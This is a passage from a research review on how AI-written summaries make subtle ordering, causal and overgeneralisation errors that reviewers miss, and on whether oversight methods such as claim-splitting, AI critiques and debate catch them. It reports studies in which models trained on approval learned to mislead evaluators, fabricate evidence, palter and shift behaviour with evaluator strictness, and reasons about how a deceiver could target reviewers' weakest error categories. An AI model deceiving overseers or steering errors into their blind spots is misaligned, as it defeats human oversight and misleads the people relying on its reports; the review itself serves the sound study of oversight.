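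The researchers call this a circumstantial inference. It made up about 38 percent of the two language models' errors and 1 percent of BART's. A reader who draws the same conclusion from the conversation has no reason to object to it in the summary. The mistake may be harmless in a chat about childcare, but a summary of a medical appointment could turn a discussion of blood sugar into a diagnosis of diabetes.

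The types of reference error also changed. In BART's summaries, 95 percent of these errors were wrong or unclear pronouns and similar references, while in the language models' summaries, 58 percent of them attributed a statement or action to the wrong person. A reader can sometimes spot an unclear pronoun from the summary alone, but usually needs the conversation to see that a statement was attributed to the wrong speaker.

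"Logical errors" fell from over half of the older models' errors to 17 percent of GPT-4's. This category includes wrong verbs and negations as well as events in the wrong order, so the figures don't show whether ordering errors became rarer. Overall, GPT-4 did better than the older models, with errors in about 23 percent of its summaries.

The comparison used the same conversations but different annotators. Ferracane and colleagues took BART's errors from two earlier datasets and sorted them into the new categories. If the earlier annotators accepted plausible inferences as correct, the 1 percent figure is too low.

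The study also tested whether the language models' errors were harder to detect than those of older models. When asked whether a summary was consistent with the conversation, ChatGPT had a balanced accuracy of 73 percent on the older models' summaries and 60 percent on the language models'. The balanced accuracy of the researchers' own best method fell from 76 to 70 percent. But that method was slightly better at marking the exact faulty words in the language models' summaries, with an F1 score of 0.33 compared with 0.29 for the older models'.

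More recent models may have the same difficulty when reviewing summaries. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which uses a newer set of error types for dialogue summaries, found that language models still largely struggled to detect these errors.

### Findings that become too general

A summary can also mislead by dropping the limits that scientists put on a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

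- leaving out a quantity or a specific group, so that a result from one trial seems to apply to everyone
- changing the past tense to the present, so that what happened in a study becomes a standing fact
- turning a description into a recommendation

One abstract reported that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A reviewer who checked only the names in that sentence would pass it, because they are all correct.

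The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds when the researchers simply asked for a summary. Twenty of the original abstracts contained one.

| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 34; GPT-4 Turbo: 50 | ChatGPT-4o: 65; ChatGPT-4.5: 41 |
| Meta | LLaMA 2: 51 | LLaMA 3.3: 89 |
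| Anthropic | Claude 2: 19 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 40 |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | DeepSeek: 46 |

Most of the newer models generalised more, so both the number and share of subtle distortions rose here. Claude's count rose with each version on these medical abstracts, although Peters and Chin-Yee treat it as an exception because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts in their main analysis. ChatGPT-4.5 is a better exception, since it generalised less than ChatGPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

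Some of the differences may come from how the researchers ran the models. They used a programming interface for these older models and a website with unknown settings for most of the newer ones. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the output is. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. The two LLaMA models had the same temperature and type of access, so their rise from 51 to 89 is the strongest evidence of a change between generations.

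Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Shortening a text does not inevitably broaden its conclusions, since experts who summarised medical articles for other doctors did not generalise significantly more than the articles did.

These counts measure how often models broadened a conclusion, but not how often readers noticed. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether each broader conclusion was true. They tested the newer models in March 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

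### News answers that improved

The best evidence against a general trend towards subtler errors comes from broadcasters. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union.) They found a significant problem of some kind in 45 percent of 2,709 answers. The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier, which allows a comparison of its own journalists' ratings:

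| Significant problem | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Too little context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |
| Any problem, including sources | 51% | 37% |

Accuracy problems fell by only a fifth, while problems with context fell by about two-fifths and confusion of opinion with fact by three-quarters. The drop in accuracy problems is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two drops probably are not. If models mastered plain facts first, accuracy should have improved most.

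The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of newer models. The BBC used paid versions of some products in the first round and free versions of all of them in the second, and ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times. The ratings also depend on what journalists noticed. If misleading context became less obvious, journalists would report less of it even if it was just as common.

AI assistants still got the order and causes of events wrong. ChatGPT wrote that police reopened the investigation after a court quashed Peter Sullivan's murder conviction, but according to the BBC article, the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. Copilot wrongly implied that Elon Musk resigned as a presidential adviser because of the controversy over an alleged Nazi salute.

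Jordaan (2026) reported in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. Such audits suggest that these faults persist, but a single round of testing cannot show whether they are becoming more common.

### Why the mix might change

The simplest explanation is that models learn to get easy facts right first. A system can copy a player's score from a table by finding one number, and a reviewer can check it by looking up the same number. Placing the player correctly in a story about two teams is harder for both the system and the reviewer. This would explain why entity errors fell so much faster than coreference errors in the news summaries.

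But reviewers can easily check some things that models struggle to get right. A basketball player earns a "double-double" by reaching ten or more in exactly two of five statistics. Anyone with the figures can check this quickly, yet the three systems misused the term 23 times in 60 reports. They also repeatedly named the wrong opponent for a team's next game, because they had no information about the schedule. More capable systems could eliminate either mistake without leaving errors that are harder to catch than before.

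Developers may also remove the errors that their detectors catch. Suppose a model's texts contain 100 wrong names and 100 events in the wrong order, and a filter removes 80 of the wrong names and 30 of the ordering errors. Ordering errors now make up 70 of the remaining 90, so their share has risen from 50 to 78 percent although the model has not changed. But the filter reduces the number of both kinds of error, so filtering alone cannot explain why the number of broad scientific conclusions rose. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings contributed to that rise, because raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely.

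None of these studies directly measured the effect of a filter. A filter is also unlikely to explain the oldest results, since researchers trained the news and basketball systems mainly to imitate human-written texts, without using a factuality detector.

A third possibility is that people give better models harder work. The type of task can change the mix of errors. Pagnoni and colleagues examined pointer-generator models on both news collections and found coreference errors in 39 percent of the faulty longer summaries but 1 percent of the faulty single-sentence ones. Errors involving material from outside the article rose from 4 percent of the faulty longer summaries to 34 percent of the faulty single-sentence ones. Most differences between models on the same articles were smaller.

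In the broadcasters' study, journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 46 percent of answers about why the United States bombed Yemen. The BBC recorded 13 refusals in its first round and one in its second. A chatbot that attempts more questions about motives and disputed events has more chances to get a cause or a sequence wrong.

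Of the three explanations, the one that best fits the news summaries is that models learn easy facts first. Differences in task could account for much of the apparent trend in the story summaries. Neither explains the LLaMA results, where the task stayed the same and a subtle error became more common.

### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would give several generations of models the same sources, instructions, length limit and settings. The same annotators would check all the texts without knowing which model wrote each one. Each text would need several independent searches for errors and a final adjudication, because a single search would miss more of the subtle errors than the obvious ones and so favour models whose errors tend to be subtle.

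A separate group of reviewers would then look for the errors without help. If a model makes nₖ errors of type k per text, and these reviewers have a recall of rₖ for that type, the number they miss is

missed errors per text = Σ nₖ(1 − rₖ)

Researchers should report both nₖ and rₖ for each model. A fall in nₖ would mean that the model makes fewer errors of type k, while a fall in rₖ would mean that the errors of that type it still makes have become harder to catch. A table of error types cannot show this second change.

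The test should also include two AI judges, one that stays the same throughout and one from the same generation as each writer. The fixed judge would show whether the errors had become harder to catch. The other would show whether reviewers were improving enough to keep catching them, since newer models can be better at finding errors as well as at avoiding them.

The samples would have to be much larger than in existing studies. If the share of summaries with a false link between statements rose from 1 to 2 percent, detecting the increase by the usual statistical standards would take about 2,300 summaries from each model. Pagnoni and colleagues had 250 from each, and only two or three of BART's contained such an error.

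## What follows for oversight if errors or deceptions gather where review is weakest?

A reviewer's overall recall falls if a writer's errors shift towards the kinds the reviewer tends to miss, as with the older and newer models. Training a model on reviewers' approval could cause this shift without any intent to deceive, because it can favour the errors they overlook. A model could also cause the shift by trying to deceive reviewers. Experiments give mixed evidence for the first possibility and have not directly tested the second.

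### The same reviewer, two mixes of errors

Suppose that a share wₖ of a writer's errors are of type k, and that a reviewer's recall for that type is rₖ. Overall recall is then the weighted average

overall recall = Σ wₖrₖ

The illustration below uses two detection rates from *LongNovel*, where GPT-5.2-chat caught 82.8 percent of wrong numbers and 36.3 percent of ordering errors. It applies them to two invented mixes of 1,000 errors each, containing only these two types.

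| | Mostly number errors | Mostly ordering errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number errors: written, missed | 800, 138 | 200, 34 |
| Ordering errors: written, missed | 200, 127 | 800, 510 |
| Overall recall | 73.5% | 45.6% |
| Ordering errors as a share of missed errors | 48% | 94% |

In the first mix, ordering errors are 20 percent of the writer's errors but 48 percent of those that survive review and reach the reader, because each one is 3.7 times as likely as a number error to get through. They are only 10 percent of the errors the reviewer reports, so anyone who judged the writer from those reports would think ordering errors were rare.

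A second review of the same kind would catch 60 percent of the errors that survived the first, compared with the first review's 73.5 percent, even if the two reviewers' misses were independent. Of the errors still left, 77 percent would be ordering errors.

### What training on approval favours

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. An error that raters overlook doesn't lower the answer's rating, so training can preserve it even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

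Training on approved drafts changes the mix of errors much as a developer's filter does. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 drafts are sound, 20 contain a wrong number and 20 have events in the wrong order, and the next version's output has the same mix as the drafts the reviewer approved. With the two borrowed rates, number errors would fall from 20 percent of drafts to 4.5 percent, but ordering errors would fall only to 16.7 percent.

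An error becomes more common only if reviewers approve drafts containing it more often than the average draft. This is more likely when the model is weak. If only 20 of the 100 drafts were sound and the rest were evenly split between the two errors, ordering errors would rise from 40 to 49 percent of drafts after one round. Further rounds would eventually favour sound drafts, if the model can write them and reviewers approve them at least as often as faulty ones.

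Reviewers may like accurate drafts less than faulty ones, for instance if the faulty draft is more confident. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that readers preferred deceptive answers more often when the model committed to them more strongly. Training on preferences also made models commit more strongly to deceptive answers, while their reported belief in those answers changed little.

### An experiment with human evaluators, and a failed replication

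*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea with human reviewers. The researchers trained small models of the time on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short computer program.

The researchers then recruited 35 people to evaluate the answers and 10 students to evaluate the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

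After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of arguments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
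| Questions | Predicted preferences of general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' recall fell in all three comparisons, from 59 to 35 percent, from 53 to 30 percent and from 70 to 52 percent. They still seemed to be trying as hard, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and slightly more time than before on the programs. A model trained on correctness itself misled them far less often.

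Before training, the models' false causal reasoning was often obvious. After training, it was subtler, and some arguments selectively quoted real parts of the passage to support the wrong answer. Reviewers find both kinds of fault hard to catch. But Wen and colleagues chose these arguments as examples and did not count errors by type, so evaluators may have found every kind of error harder to spot.

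The experiment also had a serious flaw, which *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found by examining its code. The model that predicted ratings never saw the passage, and the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, in 86 to 88 percent of cases the shortened passage lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model in training therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the training signal could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

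Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general preferences, this time with the full passage, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, but in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 percent. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

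The replication by Chandna and colleagues covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. It also leaves the programming result largely unresolved, because the code cut off only about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since people often cannot check everything either. Their results still suggest what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward can check the facts, but they are weak evidence about RLHF under normal conditions. Chandna and colleagues themselves consider the general risk plausible.

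### Later experiments on approval and persuasion

Later studies have found that rewarding approval can make models less truthful, but their findings differ on whether the falsehoods become subtler. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as assistants in a simulated shop, advising users who could see each product's price but not its features.

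When an assistant did not know whether a product had the feature a user wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9 percent of cases before training and 84.5 percent after. When it knew that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The models' answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the change came less from confusion about the facts than from a weaker commitment to reporting them.

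These are blatant falsehoods that anyone with the product's specifications could have caught. They fit the idea that errors grow where review is weak, because users could not check a feature before choosing. But the study did not compare claims about features with claims users could check, such as the price, so it cannot show that errors moved to the claims users could not check.

Training for other forms of approval has had similar effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences and found that small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on an AI judge's approval could learn to score well with other AI judges by deceiving them.

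*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a drift towards subtle errors. The researchers trained two small models to act as prosecutors in cases based on historical London trials, each with a fixed list of evidence. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the prosecutor moved a juror, played by another model, towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

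When the researchers showed the claims to the prosecutor models beside the evidence, the models recognised later fabrications more easily than earlier ones. We might have expected the opposite if training had pushed the fabrications towards the juror's blind spots. The juror's belief in conviction had kept rising, so training probably put no pressure on the prosecutors to become subtler. A reviewer who lets even crude fabrications through may get more of them rather than subtler ones.

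In another version of the experiment, a judge model penalised 11 forbidden strategies. After 200 training steps, the prosecutors used less than half as many of them as at the start. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as threats, while distortions of the evidence were harder to remove. A reviewer's weaknesses could produce this kind of shift in the mix of strategies. However, the same judge imposed the penalties and counted the results, so it neither penalised nor counted any distortion it could not recognise.

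### Misleading people with true statements

A writer can also create a false belief without making a false statement. Suppose a report says that a school appointed a new head and exam results then rose. Both statements are true and in the right order, but results had been rising just as fast for three years before the appointment. Leaving out the earlier rise encourages readers to credit the new head. A reviewer who checked each sentence against the school's records would find nothing wrong.

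Paltering is the deliberate use of true but misleading statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies forms of deception by AI models, distinguishes paltering from fabrication and omission. It uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for cases such as an accurate quotation taken out of context.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether models mislead in this way when given a reason to. Each of its 160 scenarios gave a model three favourable and three unfavourable facts about something a person had to decide on, such as a fund or an insurance plan. The model summarised the facts twice, once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution that wanted, say, more people to enrol. The institution did not instruct the model to mislead anyone.

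The 12 models in the test rarely left facts out. With the institutional goal, they included 98.9 percent of the favourable facts and 98.5 percent of the unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3 and 99.6 percent in the neutral summaries. The larger differences were in presentation:

| Measure | Average change with an institutional goal | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Favourable facts came first in about one more of the nine possible pairs | 11 of 12 |
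| Wording | About one in five statements moved a step towards the goal, such as from neutral to favourable | 12 of 12 |
| Share of the text given to favourable facts | Varied by model | 7 of 12 |

In one example, a family is considering an insurance plan that could cost up to $8,900 a year. Both summaries mention all six facts. The neutral one warns that the high limit and the lack of cover outside the plan's network make costs unpredictable. The other calls the limit "just $8,900" and the restricted cover an "emergency safety net". It also says the restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the facts support.

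That last claim is a causal-link error, and a reviewer who checked only whether the summary covered all six facts would miss it. The study's measure of wording would not show that it is an error either, because the measure scores how favourable a statement sounds, not whether it adds an unsupported claim. The rest of the bias is easier to see by comparing the two summaries than by checking either one against the facts.

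Readers can recognise the bias when it is strong and they can compare summaries against the facts. Two annotators saw pairs of summaries alongside all the facts, but did not know which summary in each pair had been written with the institutional goal. In 56 percent of their judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, they picked the institutional summary as giving a more favourable impression than the facts warranted, compared with 14 percent for the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. The study did not test how many readers would notice the bias from one summary alone, as a customer would have to.

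Stronger models were not consistently more neutral. The two GPT-5.4 models had the lowest average distortion, but a reasoning version of DeepSeek v4 had the highest. Distortion was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios, and most models showed almost none in legal ones.

### Do deceptions gather in the weak categories?

None of these studies shows that deceptive statements gather in the categories where reviewers have the lowest recall. *JANUS* measures the order in which a summary presents facts, such as benefits before risks, which is different from misstating when events happened. The scenarios also do not show that a model chose its presentation because reviewers would overlook it, since it may have been imitating how salespeople write.

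Liang and colleagues found that paltering rose by 57.8 percent after training for user satisfaction, the largest increase among the four forms of misleading language they measured. But unsupported claims rose almost as much, by 55.6 percent. In two other sets of tests, paltering rose by only about 4 to 8 percent, no more than some of the other forms.

Not every false statement is a deception. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether claims the models had fabricated were true. The models often said they were, particularly when asked in the middle of the trial, so some of the fabrications were probably mistakes that the models could not recognise. Extra training made the models nearly perfect at identifying fabrications but hardly changed how often they used forbidden strategies, so being able to recognise a falsehood did not stop them from using one.

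The lack of evidence that deceptions gather where reviewers are weakest is only mildly reassuring, because most studies rely on a human or AI judge to find the deceptions, and that judge will undercount the kinds it has trouble detecting. *JANUS* partly avoids this problem by comparing two summaries of a set of facts that is fully known in advance.

### Average recall or worst-category recall?

For honest mistakes, average recall is a reasonable measure if the mix of errors in the test resembles the mix in use. But a deceiver might choose which types of error to make. In the illustration with two types, a deceiver who made only ordering errors could lower the reviewer's overall recall to 36.3 percent, however well the reviewer caught numerical errors. Worst-category recall, the lowest recall for any type, is therefore a safer guide to how well a reviewer would do against a deceiver.

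The two measures can also favour different improvements. Suppose a developer can either raise recall for number errors from 82.8 to 95 percent or raise recall for ordering errors from 36.3 to 50 percent. If four-fifths of the errors are wrong numbers and the rest are ordering errors, the first option raises average recall from 73.5 to 83 percent and the second raises it to only 76 percent. But only the second option improves worst-category recall, which rises from 36.3 to 50 percent.

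Worst-category recall is harder to measure, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. If a reviewer's true recall is 60 percent for each of eight error types and a test has 25 errors of each type, the lowest of the eight results will average about 46 percent by chance alone. The measure also depends on how researchers group the errors, since a broad category such as "entity error" can hide a reviewer's weakness at catching role swaps.

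A more basic objection is that a model may lack information about which categories reviewers check poorly. The prosecutor models, for example, became worse at recognising fabrications during training, which would make it hard for them to place falsehoods strategically. But models can respond to information about their reviewers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that gives a model labels for how strict its evaluator is. The method cut the rate at which the model wrongly agreed from about 48 to 22 percent, though results varied widely between training runs. The rate rose again when the labels implied a more permissive evaluator.

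In that study, the researchers trained the model to use the labels, which described how strict the evaluator was in general. A model would need much more detailed knowledge to target causal or ordering errors. But training on approval can favour errors that reviewers miss even if the model knows nothing about the reviewers. The objection therefore applies to planned deception but not to drift caused by training.

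Subtle distortions may also do less harm than obvious ones. If so, recall alone is the wrong measure, and an overseer should look at the harm from an error of type k multiplied by the chance of missing it:

expected harm = hₖ(1 − rₖ)

Suppose a wrong dose does ten units of harm and a wrong order of symptoms does two. With the borrowed recalls, the expected harm is 1.7 units for the dose and 1.3 for the order, so the dose deserves more attention even though the reviewer catches more errors of that kind. Order could deserve more attention in another document, such as one where blame for an accident may depend on whether a company received a safety warning before or after it.

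Evidence suggests that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, can be harmful even when it is subtle. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form of misleading language reduced the value of users' decisions. The estimated loss from paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after, making it the most harmful form, while the loss from unsupported claims fell from 0.58 to 0.53. These estimates depend on an AI judge's labels for categories on which people agree poorly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18), though the judge matched the majority view of human annotators in 70 to 90 percent of cases.

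Repeated review can also make a persistent deceiver easier to catch. If a reviewer has an independent 36.3 percent chance of catching each ordering error, the chance of catching at least one of five such errors is about 90 percent. But an average recall of 36.3 percent could also mean that the reviewer always catches certain ordering errors and never catches others, in which case repeated review would not expose the others.

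Reviewers can learn more from the direction of errors than from their number. Honest mistakes about a company should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. If each direction is equally likely, ten independent errors have only a 1 in 512 chance of all pointing the same way. An overseer can notice such a pattern without catching every error, but needs to keep records across many texts. *JANUS* similarly relies on a consistent shift across 160 scenarios to show bias, since listing one benefit before one risk proves nothing.

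A single deception leaves no such pattern. If one false sequence of events could lead to an irreversible decision, the overseer has to rely on the chance of catching that one error. At the borrowed rate, the reviewer would miss it 64 percent of the time, unless another method, such as debate or AI-written critiques, improved recall for that type of error.

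## Which review methods recover the missed kinds of error?

Errors of order and cause are rare in most texts and tests, so a review method can improve overall recall and still miss them. Hardly any studies of review methods report results by type of error, so we often have to judge from how a method works whether it would help with the types that reviewers miss.

### Splitting a text into claims

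Many automatic checkers split a text into short claims and compare each one with the source. A reviewer who must judge every claim is less likely to skip a wrong name in the middle of a long sentence. In the short-story study, GPT-4 caught more of the faulty summaries that were harder to detect by checking individual claims than by judging each summary as a whole, though it also raised more false alarms.

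*CREDENCE* (2026) illustrates the process with a sentence about two events in Albert Einstein's life, the publication of special relativity in 1905 and the award of a Nobel Prize in 1921, joined by "and". The program splits the sentence at that word, then replaces "He" in the second claim with "Albert Einstein", so that each claim has one name and one date to look up and a reviewer can check the second without the first.

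The same steps can hide other errors. If a summary uses "he" without having named anyone, a program that fills in a name removes the mistake before the reviewer sees it, much as annotators filled in the name in their heads. *CREDENCE* also tests whether each claim is a single statement, and a claim with an adverbial clause fails. Clauses that begin with "because" or "after" are usually adverbial, so claims that use them to state a cause or an order of events usually fail.

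In this invented example, a summary reports each event correctly but puts them in the wrong order. A newspaper reports that a footbridge collapsed on Monday, the council received an engineer's report of cracks in it on Wednesday, and the head of roads resigned on Friday. The summary reads: "The council received an engineer's report of cracks in the footbridge. The bridge then collapsed, and the head of roads resigned."

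| What the reviewer checks | Dates in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The council received a report of cracks. | Wednesday | True |
| The footbridge collapsed. | Monday | True |
| The head of roads resigned. | Friday | True |
| The report arrived before the collapse. | Wednesday and Monday | False |
| The collapse came before the resignation. | Monday and Friday | True |

A reviewer who checks only the first three rows will pass the summary, although it wrongly implies that the council had a warning. Reviewers can catch this error by treating each link between events as a separate claim, as in the last two rows.

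A reviewer can confirm the order of all 45 pairs of events in a ten-event summary with nine checks, one for each neighbouring pair. If each event came before the next, the whole sequence is right. This works only if the source makes the order of each neighbouring pair clear. Causes still need their own checks, because knowing that the head of roads resigned after the collapse does not show that the collapse was the reason.

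Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested both whether reviewers miss this kind of error and one version of a method for catching it. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a different order. In their example, a man called Mike is violent before his breakup with Amy, who later goes out with John. The altered version puts Amy's outing with John before the violence, so the outing seems to have provoked it.

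Each score below is the percent chance that a method rates an accurate summary above a reordered one. Guessing would score 50. All three methods used GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Average | Most obvious reorderings | Subtlest reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims | 50.5 | 50.9 | 49.7 |
| Whole summary at once | 64.2 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| Separate claims plus a check of their order | 65.3 | 69.1 | 57.9 |

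Checking claims separately was no better than guessing. Adding the order check helped a lot, but the two checks together were barely better than reading the whole summary at once, and slightly worse for the subtlest reorderings.

The scoring may be part of the reason. The order check measures the share of event pairs in the right order. In a ten-event summary, swapping two neighbouring events affects one pair in 45 and lowers the score by about 2 percent, while one false event lowers it by 10 percent. The footbridge summary shows that a single swapped pair can matter a lot, so a reviewer should report each false link instead of averaging them. Zheng and colleagues also used fairly small models, and stronger ones might do better with any of the three methods.

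A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) comes closer to the repair by requiring the model to list the relationships in a sentence before splitting it, including causes, time order, negation and who said what. This should make the model less likely to drop a "because". But it considers only one sentence at a time. If the footbridge summary had left out "then", only the order of its sentences would have implied the false sequence, and the model could easily have missed it.

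Another method splits the source, rather than the text under review, into separate facts. *DECOR* (2026) does this to detect deception, scoring how a reply treats each fact it was based on. In one case, a college had no elite partnerships, but the reply left this out and described them as "actively expanding". The method suits misleading omissions because a reviewer who checks only the claims in a reply can't see what is missing. It still treats each fact separately, so it would need a further check for their order.

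### AI-written critiques

Another approach is to give human reviewers critiques written by an AI system, each describing a possible flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues ran an early test of this at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Paid annotators looked for flaws in summaries that answered a question about a passage, such as what its setting was. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by a model.

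Human writers made a third of the summaries deliberately misleading. These summaries had to be clearly wrong but slow to detect, for example because they contradicted a passage that was hard to find or left out an important detail. Each writer recorded the intended flaw and later checked whether the annotators had found it. Annotators found 27 percent of these flaws without critiques and 45 percent with them. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

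Even with the model's help, annotators missed more than half of the intended flaws. Most of the model's critiques across all the summaries concerned missing information, and annotators found only modestly more inaccuracies. Saunders and colleagues do not distinguish among wrong names, false causes and wrong ordering.

Critiques help because checking a suspected flaw is usually easier than finding one. A reviewer who reads in a critique that the engineer's report arrived two days after the collapse only has to compare two dates. Critiques seem well suited to errors of order and cause, since *LongNovel*'s annotators agreed closely about both when they could see a correct version. They help less with disputed inferences, such as whether a story's strange figures are aliens, because there is no passage to look up.

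An AI critic can also lead a reviewer to change statements that were correct. Suppose a text has 100 statements, ten of them false, and the critic flags eight of the false ones and 12 of the true ones. In one set of texts, translators left a quarter of the false error marks in place. A reviewer who accepts all eight correct flags and a quarter of the mistaken ones would correct eight errors and spoil three true statements. One translator left 79 percent of the false marks in place. A reviewer that trusting would spoil nine or ten true statements, more than the number of errors corrected.

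This did not happen in the 2022 experiment. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the annotators' criticisms valid when the annotators had AI help and 73 percent when they did not. But Saunders and colleagues warn that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one.

### Critics for computer code

OpenAI researchers later trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs but also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT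 did.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT raised a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second annotators without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24 percent figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had raised a problem.

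The study did not cover bugs spread over many lines of a program. These are the closest equivalent in code to a false link between sentences, because each line may look correct on its own.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In some rounds, another copy of the strong model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

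| Strong model and judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. In the other three pairings, judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique produced nearly all of this improvement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

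The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges checked the answers much less often after a critic had commented. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

If it is right, it probably applies to each type of error separately. A critic that is better than a reviewer overall might be no better at noticing when events are in the wrong order. Its critiques would then not help the reviewer catch those errors, and could do harm if the reviewer stopped looking for them.

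### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know less than either of them decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their central claim is that refuting a falsehood is easier than defending it. For example, a debater who falsely claims that a council was warned before a footbridge collapsed must explain away every piece of contrary evidence, while the opponent only has to quote the dates of the warning and the collapse.

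The main objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can make an argument too long to check. If one of 1,000 steps is false and the honest debater has time to examine 20, the chance of finding the false step is 2 percent. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show the judge where the argument fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce it, but their work is theoretical.

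The objection seems weaker for errors of order than for errors of cause. A dispute about order can end quickly when the source gives the dates. A dispute about whether a new head teacher improved a school's exam results may depend on many facts, none of which settles it. But if the question is only whether the source attributes the improvement to the head teacher, the dispute should also end quickly.

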